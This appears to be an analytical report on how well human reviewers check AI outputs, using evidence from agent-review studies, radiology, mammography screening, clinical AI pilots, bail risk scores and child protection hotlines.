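The screen normally showed an amber border once a vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. When Bogg and Birrell removed this alert, participants intervened more often, both when a vehicle might need help and when it clearly didn't. The researchers had expected them to miss more problems. Participants seem to have taken the alert as a sign that the vehicle had detected that it was stopped. In terms of the error formula, the alert reduced false overrides but also the catch rate.

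The limit of five to seven vehicles applies to people who watch each one, not to assistants on call or to a person who directs a group as a whole. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports research in which one person supervised more than 100 robots without an undue workload. But a supervisor with a manageable workload could still miss a robot's mistake.

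### Checking the work of a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent is a program that operates a web browser for someone, for example to compare prices or fill a shopping basket. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check the work of Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent from Microsoft. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

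In the first experiment, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the most common error, which occurred six times, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the error, but none of them got the right answer.

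The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants saw finished tasks and judged whether the answers were correct.

| Summary of the agent's work | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the steps | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
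| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart showed that process most prominently, which may be why it did worst. But each format came with different tasks, so the checklist may have done best partly because its errors were easier to spot.

The third study removed this weakness by balancing the tasks between two versions of the interface. The new version combined the checklist with links to the agent's record of its steps. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the old version and 77 per cent with the new one. The published results imply that participants caught 13 of 24 errors (54 per cent) with each version. Accuracy differed only because participants rejected two correct answers with the old version and none with the new one. This does not establish a low false override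 rate for the new version, because seeing no false rejections among 24 correct answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per cent.

The new version helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. It also made participants who accepted a wrong answer more confident in it, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. This could matter more than the time saved, because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask for a second opinion. The catch rate of 54 per cent may be higher than it would be in daily use, because participants knew they were looking for errors and many used the browser to redo the task themselves, which would save no time in practice.

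### People and AI compared with either alone

Vaccaro and her co-authors gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures a gap in standard deviations; 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Average effect of combining people and AI |
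|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| With whichever was better alone, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| With whichever was better alone, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| With people alone, where people were better | +0.46 |
| With AI alone, where AI was better | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but when the AI was better than the person, the person usually made the results worse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate this finding when they say that teams did worse than either the person or the AI alone. The effect for creation tasks, such as writing a text, is uncertain because it comes from only 34 measurements and could be zero. The loss is better established for decision tasks, which most closely resemble final decisions. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output.

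Two tasks from the same research group show that human review can make an AI's results worse or better. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People must therefore have introduced four more errors than they corrected for every 100 reviews. In a bird identification task, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent, so people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This seems plausible, and it would mean that the share of errors people catch depends on their own skill at the task.

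Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one system. They also come mostly from experiments in which a person and an AI both made the whole decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did better. Their average result was positive, but too uncertain to rely on.

The 2025 and 2026 studies described above don't retest the central finding. Beck et al. and Grunde-McLaughlin et al. both fixed the share of wrong answers in advance, and neither measured how people did without the machine. The AI systems in the meta-analysis are now old. As newer systems outperform people at more tasks, more decisions will be of the kind where human review lowered accuracy on average, unless the way people review also changes.

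### Designs that catch more errors

Having reviewers decide for themselves before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, according to the summary of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). It makes their judgement more independent of the machine's, but they have to do the whole task, which removes most of the labour saving. The method would therefore suit a small number of serious cases better than routine ones.

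Explanations are less dependable. According to the same summary, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding an explanation made no significant difference on average. A link to the exact line of a document probably helps more than a persuasive account of the machine's reasoning, because the reviewer can confirm the line in seconds. In Lijo's model, halving the time needed to find an error halves the share of outputs with undetected errors, as long as checking is worthwhile.

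An employer can also make errors seem less rare. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. One in five of the unlabelled cells was cancerous, and participants also saw practice images with feedback. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images were cancerous than when a fifth were. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. A company could similarly mix known errors into a reviewer's work and reveal them afterwards.

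Reviewers who expect errors may also see them where there are none. Suppose the machine is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and such training raises the catch rate from 50 to 80 per cent but also raises the false override rate from 1 to 3 per cent. The final error rate then rises from 1.5 to 3.2 per cent. Adding a second reviewer can also raise the final error rate. If two independent reviewers each have a catch rate of 60 per cent and a false override rate of 3 per cent, and either can overrule the machine, together they catch 84 per cent of errors but wrongly override 5.9 per cent of correct outputs. At a machine error rate of 10 per cent, their final error rate is slightly higher than that of one reviewer.

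It would work better to have the second person examine only the changes that the first one proposes. In an invented example, suppose the first person catches 60 per cent of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of its correct decisions. The second person then approves nine in ten of the good changes and one in ten of the bad ones. The catch rate falls to 54 per cent, but the false override rate falls to 0.3 per cent. If the machine is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, review by both people lowers the error rate to about 0.8 per cent, while review by the first person alone raises it to 3.4 per cent. The second person has to look at fewer than four cases in a hundred. The example shows why someone should check a reviewer's objections to a reliable machine.

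Beck and colleagues propose a related division of labour, in which some people judge whether an output is right and others correct those flagged as wrong, so that nobody can avoid work by approving an error. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and building deliberate pauses into the software. These ideas are reasonable, but a trial of any of them would have to measure how often people override correct outputs as well as how often they catch errors.

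### What the laboratory leaves out

Trained staff may be less prone to automation bias than most laboratory participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace, who earn more by finishing quickly and who judged matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In studies where experts did their usual kind of work, the bias was much weaker or absent. These studies differed from the marketplace ones in expertise, motivation and type of task, so the comparison can't show which of these accounts for the weaker bias.

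Experience doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a study in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change their diagnosis after a conflicting suggestion. But Mitchell and colleagues point to experts who rely too much on AI just outside their speciality, such as an experienced programmer working in an unfamiliar language. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

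Other features of the laboratory probably make reviewers look better than they would be at work. Four of the seven suggestions that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, as were half the answers in Microsoft's final study. A professional reviewing a machine that errs once in 100 cases would see errors much less often and would probably miss a larger share of them. The experiments also lasted about an hour or less, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill through disuse.

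Laboratory experiments also tend to give the person and the machine the same material. This makes the comparison fair but removes one of the main reasons for a second check, which is that the person may have information the machine lacks. A doctor can examine the patient and a judge can question the defendant, while someone checking an emissions table has nothing else to consult.

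## Clinical trials and pilots with and without a doctor's final decision

Researchers can most easily test whether a doctor's extra information improves the final decision in radiology, because there they can give or withhold the patient's history and the machine's advice separately.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients under four conditions: the image alone, the image with an AI's predictions, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays and gave the probability that each abnormality was present. The researchers took the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists, not with a confirmed diagnosis.

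The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Yet showing them its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, and it slowed them by about 4 per cent. Giving them the clinical history brought their estimates about 4 per cent closer to the specialists' verdicts.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions. The advice helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI too little weight and treating its prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose an abnormality is as likely as not before anyone looks, and the radiologist and the AI each put it at 70 per cent because of the same shadow. The right estimate is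 still 70 per cent, but someone who counts the shadow twice arrives at about 84 per cent.

In their model, underweighting the AI would only waste part of its benefit, while double counting can leave a radiologist worse off than with no advice. They conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, and even an ideal combination of AI and radiologist would have scored only 0.88.

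### Other trials of AI advice

AI advice has worked better in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez (2026) describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients with the software and 40.4 per cent without it. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent with the software. The advice may work better here partly because a doctor can check a marked spot immediately by looking at it, while a probability on an X-ray gives the radiologist nothing new to look at. Much of the gain in the smaller trial came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer.

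Diagnosis from a written case looks more like the X-ray experiment. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors who had it made little use of what it could have offered. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the trial used written cases, which leave out getting the facts from a patient. Doctors can also err by trusting a model too much. Sánchez cites another trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors trained to use AI.

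Doctors may come to accept advice more readily with practice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned when the software was right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. We can't tell which from the rejection rates, because they don't show whether the radiologist or the software was right when the two disagreed.

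Each radiologist read almost twice as many scans per month, with no change in patient deaths. But total scans rose by only 16 per cent, so most of the increase per radiologist must have come from fewer radiologists sharing the work, which a hospital can arrange with or without AI. Unchanged mortality is also weak evidence of accuracy, since many missed clots would not kill the patient.

### One radiologist instead of two

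In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of this reading by randomly assigning almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

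The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on the riskier examinations the AI also marked suspicious areas. A radiologist looked at every woman's images and made the final decision, usually without a second radiologist checking it.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share of examinations with a single reader at about 90 per cent. The average examination then needs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings instead of two, a 45 per cent reduction, which is close to the 44 per cent that the trial recorded. A radiologist who makes 60 readings an hour (an invented figure) can cover 30 women an hour under double reading and about 54 under the MASAI protocol. Even if the AI became so good that no examination needed a second reader, the radiologist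 could cover only 60, twice as many as under double reading.

| | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested whether the lighter reading had led to more of them. It had not, by the standard set in advance for the trial. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher.

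The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the other extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening or would never have caused harm. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how many of the extra cases were dangerous cancers that women benefited from finding early, and how many were harmless ones for which treatment would be an injury.

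National screening programmes report similar results, though without random assignment. In Germany, among about 463,000 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women for more tests. In Denmark, AI cut radiologists' reading work by a third, while cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false alarms fell.

MASAI shows that most women did not need a second radiologist, but it did not test AI reading alone, so it can't show whether the first is needed. An earlier Swedish study, described by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, found that AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. If that holds up, average detection is a poor reason to keep the remaining radiologist. That radiologist is also a less independent check than the second one was. Sánchez reviews experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply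 when the AI was wrong or had missed a cancer.

### Approval after the consultation

Reading a mammogram is quick, so removing one of two readings saves little time per patient. A consultation takes much longer, and most of it is spent collecting information. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers, tested whether an AI could collect that information and leave the decision to a doctor. The AI, a version of a system called AMIE, interviewed patients by text but was not allowed to give them a diagnosis or advice. It then wrote a note with a proposed diagnosis, a treatment plan and a draft message to the patient. A doctor later read and edited these, then either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

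Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Two comparison groups, the first of early-career doctors and the second of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the AI's job under the same restrictions. After the supervising doctor's edits and decision, independent doctors rated the overall quality of each result. They rated it favourably in 68 per cent of the AI's cases, 35 per cent of the first group's and 43 per cent of the second group's. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because the restrictions were unfamiliar to the clinicians, who normally discuss a diagnosis as they go.

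Supervision took about 60 per cent of the time that doctors had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study, so one doctor could handle about 1.7 times as many patients. That is much less than the supervision ratios of robotaxi fleets, because the doctor has to read and check every note, and the AI's notes were longer than the humans'. Doctors told the researchers that reviewing and editing the notes took a lot of effort.

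According to the raters, the supervising doctor's edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. In the terms of the error formula, false overrides outnumbered catches by about three to one. These counts should be read with caution, because many edits only shortened the text, and the raters may have disagreed with the supervisors about what a good note looks like. The supervisors also reliably corrected facts that the AI had made up or misremembered. In one case the AI had left out a pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely, which could have affected treatment.

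The first study of AMIE in a real clinic used more supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE interview 100 patients in Boston up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched each conversation live, ready to stop it, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. Another clinician then saw the patient as usual. This took more human time per patient than an ordinary appointment, so the study tested safety but could not show that AMIE saves time.

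None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, but with so few, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and the clinic had already excluded emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints. The AI's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90 per cent of cases. Raters who did not know whether a plan came from the AI or a clinician found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

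Neither study shows what happens to patients when a doctor only approves the AI's work. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes a larger, ongoing nationwide randomised study with Included Health, an American provider of virtual care.

### No doctor for the single case

An AI that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, already works without a specialist checking each image. In the trial of 900 people with diabetes that Sánchez reviews, it detected 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it.

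Doctors still see everyone the machine refers. If 200 of every 1,000 people screened had the disease, the machine would refer about 174 of them and about 74 healthy people. Eye doctors would see about a quarter of the total, and the machine would make the final decision for the rest, including about 26 people whose disease it had missed. The frequency of the disease, as well as the quality of the software, limits how many people can be screened for each one a doctor sees. A better machine would refer fewer healthy people, but that ratio could not rise above five, because one person in five would still need a doctor.

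A hospital could divide chest X-rays in the same way, by letting software report the clearly normal ones and sending the rest to a radiologist. The results of Agarwal and colleagues give this some support, because their AI was most useful when it was confident that an abnormality was absent. But their experiment tested the software on only two broad kinds of abnormality, and reporting an X-ray as normal implies that it shows no abnormality of any kind.

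In early 2026, Utah allowed an AI to renew prescriptions. Doctronic runs the system, which can renew about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The patient answers clinical questions online and pays $4. If the AI finds no problem, it is meant to send the renewal straight to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the request to a doctor.

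Human review of AI prescription renewals in Utah was supposed to shrink in stages. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and then the AI handles that class alone. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, gives the figure as the first 250 patients, which would mean much less checking if that number covers all the drugs together.

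Even 250 renewals per class are weak evidence for removing the doctor. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm a patient, there is a 78 per cent chance that a sample of 250 contains no such case. Finding none would give 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1.2 per cent. That limit might be good enough for a drug whose worst likely effect is a headache, but not for one where a mistake can be fatal.

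The pilot has so far produced results only for its supervised phase, in which a doctor or other licensed practitioner must authorise every request. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found ways to manipulate the system, but the office judged that the system's safeguards protected ordinary users.

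Results for the first five months came out in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. If doctors had handled only the other 28 per cent, and each case took as long as an ordinary review, one doctor could have covered about 3.6 times as many requests as when reviewing every one. But in 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the AI would have issued a renewal that a doctor would have stopped or changed.

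How much these disagreements matter depends on whether the AI or the doctor was right. Utah's office says those in the first three months carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. But the company supplied the analysis, and its own doctors did the reviews. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the state has begun an independent review. Before the pilot, Doctronic had told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases. Agreement was lower on renewals, which should be simpler, and this suggests that a company's test on past cases is a poor substitute for a supervised trial.

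### Medical grounds for a human decision

Doctors who object to such systems argue first that important facts are often missing from the record. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* quotes Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, who points out that a patient may mention a headache or a rash while renewing a prescription. A clinician would consider whether the drug was causing it. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which supports the general point. But that history was already on record, as notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI lacked it because of privacy law and the difficulty of collecting it, so giving the AI the record would remove that part of the doctor's advantage.

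Much of what remains can be learned by asking, and AMIE did this well, covering more of the warning signs on the examiners' checklist in the simulated consultations than either group of clinicians. But a machine that interviews by text can't feel an abdomen or notice that a patient is short of breath on entering the room. The argument is therefore strong where the decision depends on an examination and weak for a mammogram, which the radiologist usually reads without meeting the woman. Prescription renewals are in between. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's office considered whether to require that Doctronic's AI have access to the patient's health record, and compared the information available to the AI with what clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a drug. That is the right comparison, because a doctor who approves a renewal in a few seconds may not learn about the rash either.

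Patients also differ in what they want from treatment, such as whether they would accept severe side effects for a few more months of life. None of these trials measured whether a decision fitted the patient's own values. The closest evidence is from the Boston study, where clinicians wrote more practical and cheaper plans than the AI. This may reflect their knowledge of what patients can manage, or only that the AI had no access to the health record. Screening involves a different value judgment, which is how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found. A health service has to decide this once for everybody, and a person has to set the threshold, but this does not require a person to read each image.

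Rare conditions are a better reason for caution, partly because the trials are too small to settle the matter. A study of 100 conversations or 60 scenarios will include few or no rare diseases. AI support increased detection of breast cancer, which is rare among the women screened but has many past examples to learn from. A disease that occurs a few times a year in a whole country provides few examples. An AI trained to find one retinal disease may also not report a tumour in the same image, whereas an eye specialist might notice it. These gaps are an argument for a doctor only if the doctor would recognise the rare condition, and people also miss more of what they seldom see.

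The argument from consent is that patients can't agree to a treatment unless someone explains it and answers their questions. This supports having a conversation before treatment, but not necessarily with the person who made the decision. In Vedadi's arrangement, a doctor made every final decision without this conversation. Patients received the decision as a written message, and the supervising doctors complained that they had no easy way to contact patients. A system that advised patients directly and passed them to a doctor whenever they had doubts might leave them better informed, even though doctors would make fewer of the decisions. None of the trials tested how well patients understood what they were agreeing to.

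### Skill after relying on AI

All these arguments assume that the doctor keeps the ability to decide well without the machine. A 2025 colonoscopy study suggests that this ability can fade. According to Sánchez, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before their hospitals introduced it and in 22.4 per cent after they had become used to it, a relative fall of about a fifth.

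The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random. Patients in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas, especially if doctors tended to use the AI for higher-risk cases. A heavier workload could also have lowered detection. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirming. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare both groups with the AI switched off.

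If the loss of skill is real, it has to be weighed against the gain from the software. In the two colonoscopy trials, AI raised detection by 14.4 and 8.8 percentage points. If detection falls by 6 points whenever the AI is off, a hospital's overall detection rate would still rise if it used AI in more than about 30 to 40 per cent of its colonoscopies. This threshold is only a rough guide because the figures come from different hospitals. It also counts every colonoscopy equally, although a doctor kept as a safeguard needs that skill most when the software has failed.

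## Court and welfare records of officials who can overrule an algorithm

Court records show a judge's mistakes in releasing people but not the mistakes in jailing them. Someone in jail has little chance to miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so the court can't find out whether they would have stayed out of trouble if released. A hospital, by contrast, can find out whether a patient it cleared later developed cancer.

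Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants but disagree about 20 of them. The judge releases ten people whom the algorithm would have jailed, and police arrest three of them again. The judge also jails ten people whom the algorithm would have released. The judge did better than the algorithm if more than three of those ten would have been arrested again, and worse if fewer would have. Nobody knows how many would have been, because they are in jail.

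*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares bail judges with a risk score in a large city in the eastern United States. Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the paper tests two extreme assumptions: that all of them would have behaved well, and that all of them would have behaved badly. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

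Rotating shifts among the city's judges helped narrow this range, because they make it more or less random which judge a person arrested at a given time and place will get. Every judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, but some release far more of them than others. If a judge releases nearly everyone below a certain risk score, that judge's records come close to showing how all such defendants behave.

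Where no judge releases quite everyone, the researchers extend the trend. For example, misconduct among released defendants might be 14 per cent for judges who release 90 per cent of a group and 14.5 per cent for those who release 95. It should then be about 15 per cent for a judge who released them all. Repeating this for groups below different risk scores gives the misconduct the algorithm would produce at any release rate. For each judge, they then calculated

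effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime before the case ends. A positive result means the judge's overrides did harm. The comparison uses the same release rate for the judge and the algorithm so that leniency isn't counted as a lack of skill.

### Bail judges against a risk score

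The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overruled the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases, and in more than half of those where it recommended detention. An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 per cent would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, but this figure is much less certain, with a plausible range from about 41 to 97 per cent.

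The defendants whom judges jailed may even have been less risky than those they released. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. If all defendants had been released, an estimated 14.7 per cent would have committed misconduct, which implies a rate of only about 9 per cent among those jailed. The margin of error is wide enough that the jailed defendants could have been somewhat riskier than those released.

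The city could use these results in two ways. It could keep its release rate and let the algorithm choose whom to release, which would prevent about 300 incidents a year, worth about $2.8 million. Or it could release everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, without raising the misconduct rate among those released. The researchers value the second option at $58 million in earnings and government benefits. It would need no algorithm, but incidents would rise from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants because more people would be free. However accurate the predictions, the city would still have to decide how much extra crime to accept for that much extra liberty.

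About 10 per cent of the judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used, so their advantage probably came from facts it did not use. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also set money bail more often, and they jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

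Neither experience nor political affiliation nor a law degree predicted which judges would do well. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but this was the only significant result among eight characteristics, and one such result may appear by chance in that many tests. Performance was fairly stable over time, so a court could in principle let only its best judges overrule the score, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which ones are best.

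The judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. Hearings took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. The results therefore describe officials reading a form, and a judge who questioned the defendant at length might do better.

### Mercy and racial gaps

"Better" in this study means less misconduct at the same release rate. The city's bail law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who frees a riskier defendant because he has small children at home makes a mistake by this measure. Arrests also measure crime imperfectly, because police make more arrests where they patrol most.

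Sentencing law gives judges more discretion. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores in Virginia's courts and found that judges were more lenient towards young offenders than the scores suggested. Youth makes reoffending more likely, but many people think it also makes an offender less blameworthy. A judge who shortens a sentence for that reason accepts a less accurate prediction to be merciful, and the decision will count as an error in a study that measures only reoffending.

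Angelova and colleagues tested whether the weaker judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. They compared how often judges released white and non-white defendants who would have behaved the same way. Only about a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm would have had, so for most judges, overrides widened the gap or left it unchanged. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on fairness, so there was no sign of a trade-off.

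Following a score doesn't always narrow racial gaps. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that the gaps grew in the courts that seemed to use the scores most. Whether overrides help or hurt probably depends on what the score contains and on which defendants judges treat leniently.

### A randomised trial

The algorithm did less well in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and others, 2024). The trial randomized whether the judge saw a risk score before ruling on bail. A decision counted as right if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would otherwise have committed misconduct, or did not impose it on someone who would have behaved.

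Randomisation lets the researchers compare the two groups without knowing how the people subject to cash bail would have behaved. Suppose the judge sees the score in 1,000 cases and not in another 1,000, and releases 700 people without cash bail in each group. Without the score, 100 of those released commit misconduct and 600 behave; with it, 90 commit misconduct and 610 behave. Because the groups are random, each contains about the same number of people who would behave if released, so the judge must have wrongly imposed cash bail on about ten fewer of them in the group with the score.

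In the trial, giving the judge the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone, or made by a language model, would have been less accurate than the judge's.

The trial appears to contradict the study of 62 judges, but the two studies used different tools in different places, and they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and Greiner tested a score together with the recommendations attached to it. Even if a score ranks people well, the recommendations can still be wrong often if they call for cash bail too frequently. A court that wanted to automate bail would have to choose a good threshold as well as a good score.

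Judges usually do more than formally approve these scores. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges who mostly decide for themselves are clearly making the final decision, but scores that hardly affect their decisions can't improve them much.

When a recommendation does change rulings, it may do so by protecting the judge from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in marginal cases. Judges can expect criticism if someone they release commits a serious crime, but nobody can prove that a person kept in jail would have been harmless. If the software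 also recommended release, the judge can share the blame, so the recommendation could change the ruling even if it provided no new information about the defendant.

### Child protection

The evidence for human discretion is stronger in child protection, where the person deciding often has information that the software lacks. When somebody calls a hotline to report suspected abuse, a worker listens to the allegation and decides whether to send an investigator. In some places, software also calculates a risk score from records the authorities already hold on the family.

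*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

A better decision here means one that relies less on a faulty score. The study did not test whether children were safer as a result, or whether the workers could have improved on software that worked properly. It still matters because laboratory comparisons of people and machines usually assume that the machine works as designed, while real systems have programming faults and missing records. A worker who has just heard that a child has a broken arm may distrust a low score without knowing what is wrong with it.

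A later analysis of the same tool found substantially smaller racial and economic gaps in the workers' decisions than the software alone would have produced. Most bail judges had the opposite result. One possible reason is that the hotline workers heard a fresh account of each case, while the judges mostly read a report.

The best evidence on what happens to the children comes from a randomised trial with 4,681 observations. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills gave some child protection workers access to an algorithm while they decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29 per cent lower when workers had access. Reducing serious harm is closer to the purpose of the work than avoiding arrests or matching a correct score, but this measure leaves out neglect that never leads to a hospital visit and the distress an investigation causes a family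 that has done nothing wrong.

The size of the effect may be less certain than the percentage suggests. If 4 per cent of cases without the algorithm had led to an injury admission (an invented figure), a 29 per cent reduction would mean about 66 admissions instead of 94. That would be a valuable improvement, but with numbers this small a second trial might well find a larger or smaller effect.

Grimon and Mills compared workers who had the algorithm with workers who didn't. The technical argument for keeping the final decision human depends on people improving on the algorithm, but this comparison shows only that an algorithm can help people decide.

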